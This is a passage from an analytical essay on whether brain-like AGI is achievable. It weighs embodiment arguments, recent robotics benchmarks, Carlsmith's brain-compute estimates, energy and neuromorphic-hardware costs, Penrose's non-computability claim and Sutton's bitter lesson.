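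Some neuroscientists have similar views about AI. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) collects short interviews with nine neuroscientists. Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University says that AI may struggle to generalise without embodiment, because training on text or images alone misses how the senses work together. Kishore Kuchibhotla of Johns Hopkins University emphasises that brains learn in order to act, while AI's tasks rarely involve movement. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London is torn between thinking that human-like general intelligence needs a physical body and suggesting that a realistic digital world might be enough if the AI had goals there. These are brief opinions rather than findings, and some may be a few years old, since Gallego treats GPT-4 as a current model.

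Gallego's digital alternative is much easier to satisfy than a requirement for a physical body. An AI agent that writes programs, runs them and fixes their errors already has something to act on and gets feedback from it. It is more debatable whether the agent has goals in his sense.

### Thinking without signals from the body

Research on decision-making gives the claim about operation some experimental support. In a study published in 1997, Antonio Damasio and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe showed no such reaction and kept choosing badly. Damasio concluded that feelings in the body help people decide.

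If so, people who receive fewer signals from the body should play worse. In 2001, the psychologists North and O'Carroll found that people whose spinal cords had been damaged at the neck played the same game about as well as anyone else. This counts against the idea that good decisions need feedback from the whole body. However, the vagus nerve connects the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, so these players still received some signals. No known patient has a normally working brain that receives nothing from the body, so nobody has tested the claim in full.

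### What lifelong paralysis shows

Byrnes replies to the embodiment objection with the example of Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an Irish writer with severe cerebral palsy. A lack of oxygen at birth left Nolan unable to speak or to control his arms or legs, though a drug later restored some muscle function (Los Angeles Times, *Christopher Nolan dies at 43; Irish poet and novelist*). He typed one letter at a time with a stick strapped to his forehead while his mother held his head (Hachette UK, *Christopher Nolan*). He published his first book at 15 and later won the Whitbread Book of the Year, a major British literary prize (RTÉ, *Writer Christopher Nolan dies, aged 43*). He also attended Trinity College Dublin.

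Nolan's case is more informative than that of someone paralysed as an adult, because he did not grow up grasping things and walking. He was in roughly the position of the kitten in the basket, yet he learned to write novels. One such person is enough to refute the claim that nobody can develop high intelligence without full control of a body.

But Nolan still had a body. He could see, hear, move his head and choose where to look, and he felt hunger and pain. Other people talked to him, moved him around and spent years helping him write. His life therefore refutes only the strongest version of the developmental claim, and it gives some support to the idea that a mind needs other people.

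Byrnes expects an AGI to need some way of acting, but thinks virtual actions could be enough, such as calling up a book and opening it at a chosen page. If an AGI turns out to need more, he argues, engineers can give it a virtual or robotic body and simulate whatever hormonal signals matter.

This is a good answer to the claim that brain-like AGI is impossible in principle. An enactivist could object that a simulated hormone differs from a real one because the program has no life to lose. That difference may affect whether an AI *cares* about anything or truly understands it, but it matters less for what the AI can do, since a simulated signal can have the same effect on its learning and choices.

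The reply leaves open how much work this would be. Nobody has a list of the bodily signals that human intelligence depends on. The list might be short, as Byrnes expects the list of inborn drives to be, or researchers might have to find the signals by trial and error.

### How far AI has got without a body

Alan Turing considered the same question in 1948. Brooks (2025) recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that Turing thought the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside". He decided this was too hard for the technology of the time, so he looked for things a machine could learn with little or no body, and suggested games, cryptography, mathematics and languages. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, but doubted it was feasible because it seemed to depend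 too much on sense organs and movement.

LLMs have shown that this doubt was mistaken. Brooks, who has spent his career on embodied intelligence, concedes that they became fluent without direct experience of anything but language. He says nearly everyone had expected a machine to need "grounding", or some experience of the things words refer to.

A defender of embodiment can answer that LLMs learned from people who had bodies. A model can learn from text that wet floors are slippery because people have slipped on them and written about it. Gallego similarly says that large models excel because "they were literally trained on us". LLMs therefore show that a system can use language well without a body of its own, but not that intelligence could arise in a world where nothing had a body. The first point matters more for a forecast because the human-written text already exists.

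Knowledge that a model learns from the internet can also guide physical movement. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a 2023 test of RT-2, a Google model that learned from web text and images before learning to control a robot. Researchers put photos of celebrities on a counter and told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although Swift had never appeared in the model's robot training data. The model had learned who she was from the web.

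### Where physical tasks defeat it

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can specify exactly where a robot arm should move. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. But it pauses for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most physical work. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, it did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that the best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths.

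Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine LLMs on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, could keep its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and made no mistakes at playing a toy piano or adding on an abacus. All nine could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing any packages, though a separate controller kept it balanced. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

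Longer jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, another simulated test from November 2026, has 16 complete jobs in places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. When models controlled free-floating grippers, the best finished five, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. When they controlled a robot with a body and two arms, none of the nine models finished any. This may be partly because small failures add up. The best model completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks, or 57.5%. If a job had six such steps, and each succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete the whole job only about 4% of the time (0.575⁶).

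The software between a model and a robot can make a big difference to performance, so a poor result does not necessarily show that these models lack some understanding that only a body can provide. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With better control software and no change to the model, it succeeded in all ten, with a median time of four minutes.

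Brooks thinks the main obstacle is touch. He cites a video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad class alone, and robots have nothing comparable. Brooks points out that engineers already had good ways to record and store speech, images and text before they trained networks on them, but nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. He therefore expects companies that train robots mainly on video to fail. In 2025 he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that a solution to the remaining problem was "a few years away".

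The robotics company Figure has since reported a result that seems to favour Huang. In 30 homes they had never seen, its robots completed 56% of attempts at tidying a living room, folding towels or making a bed. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour managed 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures are the company's own, and outsiders have not verified them. The result also doesn't refute Brooks, who quotes his colleague Benjie Holson as saying that folding towels needs little sense of touch, because a robot can see whether it has a good grip and an error of a few centimetres does no harm. Buttoning a shirt would be a better test of Brooks's argument.

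This evidence doesn't settle whether an AI without a body could be AGI. Nolan couldn't have loaded a dishwasher either, and nobody would say he lacked general intelligence. An AI could do new science without hands by designing good experiments and sending instructions to human technicians. But if AGI has to do plumbing and surgery itself, the robotics results show that current systems are still far from it.

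### Intelligence as the work of a society

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for the social claim in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't know how to prepare it safely. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha but lacked a method that people there had passed down over generations.

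In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as adult and young chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others and understanding what others intended. Humans may owe much of their success to how well they copy each other. François Chollet, an AI researcher, applied this idea to machines in a 2017 essay, arguing that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation and that an AI with a superhuman brain would not achieve much by itself.

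Byrnes replies that AIs can form societies too. They can also join ours, and LLMs have already absorbed more of our written knowledge than any person could read. This reply is mostly convincing, but a thousand copies of one model tend to share blind spots and may all miss the same error, whereas people who have lived different lives often catch each other's mistakes. Developers could reduce this problem by training the copies differently. Some of what societies know is also unwritten, as the method of preparing nardoo was until outsiders recorded it.

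Individual brains matter even if the social account is right. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have lived in the same society as the children around them but have not learned its science. Something in the human brain lets people use and add to what others know, and brain-like AGI would have to reproduce it. The standard for AGI is also what capable people can do, and they depend on books, tools and colleagues, as an AGI could. Chollet's argument is therefore more about how much one AGI could achieve alone than about whether anyone can build one.

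### What this means for each route

If the embodiment argument is right, builders of brain-like AGI would need to give it something to act on and perhaps some substitute for signals from the body. An emulation would need a body more like the original, because an adult brain has learned to control one particular body and expects certain sensations from it. The virtual body in the fly demonstration is an early attempt to provide one. People adapt to paralysis and artificial limbs, so an emulated brain might tolerate a rough substitute, but no one knows how rough it could be.

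The argument counts at least as much against mainstream machine learning. If intelligence needed a living body, an LLM in a data centre would be a worse candidate than a brain-like system with a simulated body. So a critic can't use embodiment to dismiss brain-like AGI and then predict that chatbots will reach AGI.

A brain-like system may still be harder to train in practice. LLMs learn from records of other people's experience, while a system that learns as a child does would need a lot of its own. An 18-year-old has been awake for roughly 105,000 hours. A thousand robots could collect that many hours in less than five days, but only if the learning algorithm could combine their separate experiences, which no brain has to do. Otherwise, developers would have to wait years for the system to learn or train it in a simulated world that runs faster than the real one. Simulations are least reliable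 for the things robots handle worst, such as friction, cloth and touch.

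## The argument that ordinary computer chips cannot do what neurons do

The last of the seven opinions Byrnes collected is that ordinary silicon chips aren't suitable for running a brain-like program. Some people mean that chips could run the program but would use far too much electricity. Others think the brain's algorithms need neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons and their spikes. A few think no computer can do what a brain does, because some of what happens in a brain can't be computed.

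### How much computation a brain does

The most thorough public estimate is in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication) per second, or FLOP/s, would be *enough* to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

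The method he trusts most estimates the cost of modelling the signals between cells. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that a spike reaches each one 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. That is slow for a neuron, but spikes take a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Each spike that arrives at a synapse nudges the next neuron's voltage, which a program can imitate with a single addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the details matter:

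10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He thinks learning and the process that determines whether each neuron spikes would probably fit within the same range. Neuropeptides and other slow signals may be essential to behaviour, as they seem to be in the worm, but he expects them to add little to the total. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, so a program would not have to update these signals often.

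Other methods give different answers:

| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from a simple account of what the retina does | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Compare the brain's internal communication with a computer's | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Apply a physical limit to the brain's energy use | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

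The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This gives a limit on FLOP/s only if the brain erases at least one bit for each operation a computer would need, which Carlsmith finds plausible but not certain.

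Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows which details matter, as the two retina estimates show. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, and the networks that best predict its output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith explains in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), that these networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain then multiplies the estimate by a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy.

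The choice of how to model each neuron makes a similar difference. A program that updates every synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Using such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also noticed that experts start from different assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want a reason to add to it, while others start with all the biochemistry and want proof that they can leave something out. With so little evidence either way, where experts start largely determines their answer. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

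### What today's chips can do

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that companies began using widely in 2025, can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough. On paper, one B200 exceeds his central estimate, and about 22 would reach the top of his preferred range, 10^17.

The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt. If each accelerator takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a gigawatt runs 500,000 of them:

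500,000 × 4.5 × 10^15 ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

This would be enough for about two million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or for two at 10^21. So even if the brain needs a million times more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate, a single site could supply the arithmetic. (A detailed emulation might need more.)

Byrnes thinks AGI will need much less than a data centre. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AGI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

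Byrnes's main reason is that simulating neurons as they run an algorithm is wasteful compared with running the algorithm directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers itself, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, the Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, but reproducing it perfectly required a PC running at 3 gigahertz. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s more than enough, provided that someone understands the brain's algorithm well enough to rewrite it for silicon.

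Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The PC's graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to go through 100 gigabytes ten times per second, but it holds only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes has kept his probabilities roughly the same, although an AGI that needed 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card. An AGI that had to store one byte for every synapse would need 100 terabytes, or more than 4,000 such cards.

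### The electricity bill

The brain's 20 watts is the usual evidence that silicon is hopelessly inefficient. Byrnes's answer is to suppose that a brain-like AGI needs 1,000 times as much power as a brain and see what it would cost:

1,000 × 20 watts = 20 kilowatts, and 20 kilowatts for one hour = 20 kilowatt-hours.

A machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would use about 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity every hour, which costs $2 to $4 at 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many employers pay people much more than that per hour, so the machine could still be cheaper to run than a person is to employ.

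The chips would cost more than the electricity. Twenty kilowatts would run about ten accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. If each cost $40,000 and ran continuously for four years, the ten would cost about $11 an hour. At 10,000 times the brain's power consumption, the chips would cost about $114 an hour and the electricity $20 to $40. That would be too expensive for most jobs, but not for work that requires a scarce specialist. Inefficiency could therefore restrict what people use AGI for without preventing anyone from building it.

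Comparing watts can also be misleading, because an accelerator serves many users at once. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) re-examines the brain's supposed advantage by comparing energy per token. By a rough calculation, a person speaking 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per token. If a 1,000-watt accelerator generates 1,000 tokens per second across all its users, it uses only 1 joule per token. This doesn't prove that the chip is more efficient overall, because a speaker's brain is also seeing, balancing and learning, but it makes an argument based only on the brain's 20 watts much less convincing.

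Training is a separate cost. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the roughly 105,000 hours that an 18-year-old has spent awake come to

10^15 × 105,000 × 3,600 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations.

Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used around 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about fifty times as many as one artificial childhood would take. So developers could run one if they had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a child. They don't have such an algorithm, and finding one could take thousands of failed runs.

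Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk, that the equivalent ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the difference. A brain-like system might not have the brain's ratio, and low running costs would not help a company that couldn't afford to train the system.

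### What neuromorphic chips do differently

An ordinary computer keeps its memory separate from the circuits that do arithmetic, and moving numbers between them often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. In a brain, a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it.

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that this undermines Byrnes's comparison. Graphics processors reach their advertised speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large blocks of numbers together. Brain activity is sparse, meaning few neurons spike at any moment. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses every second and the program must fetch one byte for each, it needs to read 10^14 bytes per second. The gaming card can read 10^12 and a B200 about 8 × 10^12. The program would therefore need about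 100 of the cards or 13 B200s, even if they could read scattered data at full speed, which they can't.

LLM companies reduce this problem by reading a model's weights once and using them for many customers' requests. If copies of a brain-like AGI each kept learning from their own experience, their weights would gradually become different, so the copies could not share a single read.

Neuromorphic chips put small amounts of memory next to many simple processors. A processor is mostly idle until a spike arrives, so inactive parts of the network use little energy. Some chips can also adjust a synapse using only nearby information, without sending an error signal back through the whole network as ordinary training does.

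Intel announced Hala Point in 2024. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses up to 2,600 watts. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and runs on about 2,000 watts. SpiNNcloud, a German company, said in 2025 that a machine it was building for Leipzig University would be able to simulate at least 10.5 billion neurons. The machine's chips contain small conventional processors that run programs imitating neurons.

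The neuron counts are more impressive than the synapse counts. Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has at least a thousand. It would take about 1,000 Darwin Monkeys to hold 10^14 synapses, and they would draw 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times as much as a brain. About 530 Nvidia B200s could store the same number of synapses at one byte each, and at 2 kilowatts per chip they would draw about half as much power as the Darwin Monkeys. This comparison doesn't account for how well each machine handles spikes, and Nvidia uses a more advanced manufacturing process. Still, present neuromorphic machines, like GPUs, are far less efficient than the brain.

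Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have the more ambitious goal of designing a neuromorphic computer that would have as many neurons as the human cortex and draw 10 kilowatts. They calculate that it could run 250,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a brain, but nobody has built it.

### What spiking models have achieved

In September 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, one of the largest language models that use spikes, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The team reported that the smaller version began answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than a standard model. But they built it by converting Qwen2.5, an ordinary LLM, and it recovered only about 90% of Qwen2.5's performance. Much of the speed also came from a method of relating distant parts of a text that takes less computation and doesn't require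 spikes. The model ran on graphics processors, so it is weak evidence that spiking models need special chips.

In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2, the neuromorphic chip inside Hala Point. They estimated that it would run up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small graphics processor, using half the energy. These gains are useful for a phone or a sensor, but the model is hundreds of times smaller than the leading LLMs.

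Engineers can also place memory close to the processors without using spikes. IBM did this with its NorthPole chip, and in 2024 its researchers reported large energy savings on a model with three billion parameters. Mainstream machine learning may therefore be able to get some of the benefits of imitating the brain's layout.

### Whether the hardware shapes the algorithms

The influence of hardware on research is a better argument for neuromorphic computing than the field's current results. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware, whether or not they are the best. Neural networks made slow progress for decades, partly because ordinary processors ran them badly, and took off after researchers moved them to graphics chips developed for video games. If the brain's algorithm depends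 on sparse activity and local learning, it may look worse than an LLM in every experiment that people can afford to run. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also suggested that learning could exploit the quirks of a particular piece of analogue hardware.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, makes a stronger claim based on physics. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains are already close to the practical limits of efficiency, economically competitive AGI will have to be neuromorphic or brain-like. The premise is disputed. Byrnes notes that a nerve fibre uses energy to move a spike without computing anything, and that a typical spike in the cortex uses tens of billions of times the energy scale that appears in Landauer's principle. However, Cannell's practical limits include the energy needed to move signals, so neurons could be far from Landauer's limit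 and still hard to improve on. Even so, a company whose electricity costs $3 an hour doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency, at least until competitors approach it.

An ordinary computer can run any algorithm that a digital neuromorphic chip can, though the choice of hardware affects the cost and the time. That difference could delay the discovery of brain-like AGI. If graphics processors ran the right algorithm 1,000 times slower than special hardware, a one-day experiment would take almost three years, and researchers might give up on the idea. If small versions of the algorithm already worked well, researchers could test those on ordinary chips and design better hardware later, but nobody knows how well a small version would work.

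Energy efficiency matters most in robots. A humanoid robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery could power a 20-kilowatt computer for six minutes. If the job tolerated a short delay, the robot could instead connect to a data centre and run its reflexes on a small onboard chip.

### Whether a computer can do what a brain does at all

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known case that computers can't do everything brains do, developing an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a statement that the rules can't prove, although someone who knows the rules are consistent can see that it is true. Penrose argues that if a mathematician's reasoning followed such a set of rules, the mathematician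 could see the truth of a statement those rules can't prove, which is a contradiction. He concludes that mathematical understanding isn't the running of a program.

Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument reject it. The mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent to see that the unprovable statement is true. Human reasoning might follow rules too complicated for anyone to check their consistency, and since mathematicians make mistakes, the rules might be inconsistent.

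Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer can imitate. Ordinary computers can simulate standard quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly, so he proposes new physics in which gravity makes quantum states collapse in a non-computable way. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to act. Hameroff and colleagues responded with a revised figure of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which is still shorter than the time a neuron takes to act. In a 2024 experiment, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Supporters see this as encouraging, but microtubules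 do many ordinary jobs in cells, and the experiment did not test whether any process in them is non-computable.

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, known for connecting brains to machines, has a different objection. He and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argued in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that the brain is partly analogue. They wrote that electrical activity in bundles of nerve fibres creates electromagnetic fields, which in turn affect the neurons, and that no digital computer can reproduce this continuous interaction.

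Electric fields in the brain can affect nearby neurons, though it is unclear how much this contributes to thinking. A computer may still be able to simulate a continuous process like this, since weather is continuous and computers approximate it well enough for forecasts. An approximation of the brain may not need to be very fine. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that a neuron's voltage carries only 6 to 7 bits of information, or roughly a hundred distinguishable levels, before noise hides finer detail.

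Small errors in a digital copy could still grow. In one large simulation that Carlsmith describes, changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. The copy would therefore soon stop matching the original brain's exact activity. But real brains are noisy too, and people remain competent when a neuron fires at a slightly different moment.

If a person could reliably solve a class of problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, that would be strong evidence that the brain does something non-computable. Such an ability would be hard to confirm, because a program could also produce any finite list of correct answers. Physicists could also provide evidence by discovering a non-computable process and showing that neurons use it. Neither has happened. Carlsmith describes the opposite assumption,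 that powerful enough computers can perform the brain's cognitive tasks, as widely shared among scientists and others, though he lists Penrose and Nicolelis among the sceptics.

Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses a non-computable process, AGI on ordinary chips would be impossible only if the same work couldn't be done without that process. Penrose chose mathematics as his example, and in 2025 AI systems running on ordinary chips earned a gold-medal score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He could reply that these systems don't understand the mathematics. But if programs can do the work without understanding it, AGI could arrive even if he is right about the mind.

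## The argument that AI need not imitate the brain, and what neuroscience has contributed so far

Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and many people in AI expect machines to reach general intelligence without imitating brains. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, report the usual refrain as "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes". Written out, the argument is roughly:

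1. For most of history, the only heavier-than-air flyers that people could study were animals.
2. Engineers now build machines that fly faster and carry more than any bird, using fixed wings and engines.
3. So engineers can sometimes reproduce a natural ability without copying how nature produces it.
4. General intelligence may be another such ability.

The conclusion that AI need not imitate the brain is modest and hard to deny. But forecasters need to know whether a method unlike the brain's will be easier to find, and this conclusion gives no reason to think it will.

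### What the Wright brothers took from birds

The standard reply is that the pioneers of flight did study birds. In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The pilot of the Wrights' first aeroplane kept it level in much the same way, by pulling cables that twisted the wings. But the brothers did not copy the flapping. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, and George Cayley had realised a century earlier that a fixed wing could provide the lift while something else pushed the machine forward.

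Orville Wright later gave birds less credit, writing in a 1941 letter that he couldn't think of anything the brothers had first learned from them. He said they had worked out a principle and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it too. So even for the aeroplane, it is unclear whether nature supplied a key idea or only confirmed it. The brothers also relied on testing as many as 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, a method that had little to do with birds.

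Zador and colleagues add that aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, while many AI researchers are trying to match people. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study how birds do it. This is a good argument about robots that have to move like animals, but it is less convincing for mathematics or programming, where a machine can meet the human standard in any way that works.

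The analogy also doesn't show which features of the brain are unnecessary for intelligence, as flapping is for flight. We know that feathers are optional and that the shape of the wing matters because we have a theory of aerodynamics, but we have no comparable theory of intelligence. People who accept the analogy can therefore still disagree about which features, such as spikes or the cortex's learning algorithm, an AI would need.

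### The bitter lesson

The history of AI is more direct evidence than the history of flight. In his influential essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, he wrote, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone else does much better with a general method that can use far more computation, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

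Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In the 1970s, statistical methods beat speech recognition systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem able to make use of unlimited computation.

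Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued for embodiment, disagreed within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the designers of convolutional networks, one of the great successes of machine learning, had built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Without this, he thought, learning would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also argued that choosing a network's design and assembling its training data take just as much human ingenuity as programming knowledge directly.

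A later experiment partly supports both of them. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image-recognition networks with much less built-in knowledge of how pictures work. With about 1.3 million training images, these networks did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million, they did as well or better. The built-in knowledge helped when data was scarce and became unnecessary once there was enough, as Sutton would expect. But a machine meant to learn from as little experience as a child does would have little data, which is when built-in knowledge helps most.

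### Whether the lesson applies to the brain's learning algorithm

Some readers take Sutton to mean that AI researchers can ignore the brain. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) says his essay seems to imply that seeking insights from theoretical neuroscience or psychology is useless for progress in AI.

Sutton's argument doesn't go that far. He warns against building in the *contents* of minds, such as ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, and recommends building in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". A learning algorithm is such a method, even if researchers find it by studying the brain. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, the algorithm he wants researchers to find is the kind of method Sutton wants them to build.

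The programmer George Hotz, whose company makes driver-assistance software, has suggested that programmers may build into an AI system whatever evolution built into humans, but should leave the rest to learning. In *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024), he notes that human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones, because people learn about them from experience. He concludes that a self-driving car's code shouldn't mention them either.

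The two tests can give different results. The Thousand Brains Project, which develops software based on a theory of the cortex, gives every learning module a built-in way of representing where things are in three-dimensional space. According to the theory, the cortex has something similar, so if the theory is right, this feature might pass Hotz's test. But space is one of the things Sutton says not to build in. Inborn drives, such as paying attention to faces, raise the same problem. They seem to have evolved because they were useful, but a developer with enough data might not need them.

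LLMs may not follow the lesson either. Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. LLMs use general methods and enormous amounts of computation, but they learn mostly from text where people have recorded their discoveries.

### Which way the ideas travelled

Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience helps AI in two ways. It can inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones, because finding that the brain uses an algorithm is a reason to think the algorithm belongs in a general intelligence. Orville Wright's account of birds fits the second. The best-known examples of borrowing from neuroscience are a mixture of the two.

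Early neural networks clearly drew on ideas about the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical devices. The lecture slides *ai milestones* record that Marvin Minsky built a network of 40 artificial neurons in 1951, using a learning rule based on a theory of synapses, and that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 classified images of 20 by 20 points. But backpropagation, the method that trains modern networks by working out how much each weight contributed to an error, came mainly from calculus and control theory.

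Neuroscience also gave people a reason to persist with neural networks. In a panel discussion published by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre that studies brains and AI, Geoffrey Hinton said it seems implausible at first that a big network of simple units could do complicated things just by changing the strengths of its connections. He said people explored the idea because brains seem to work that way.

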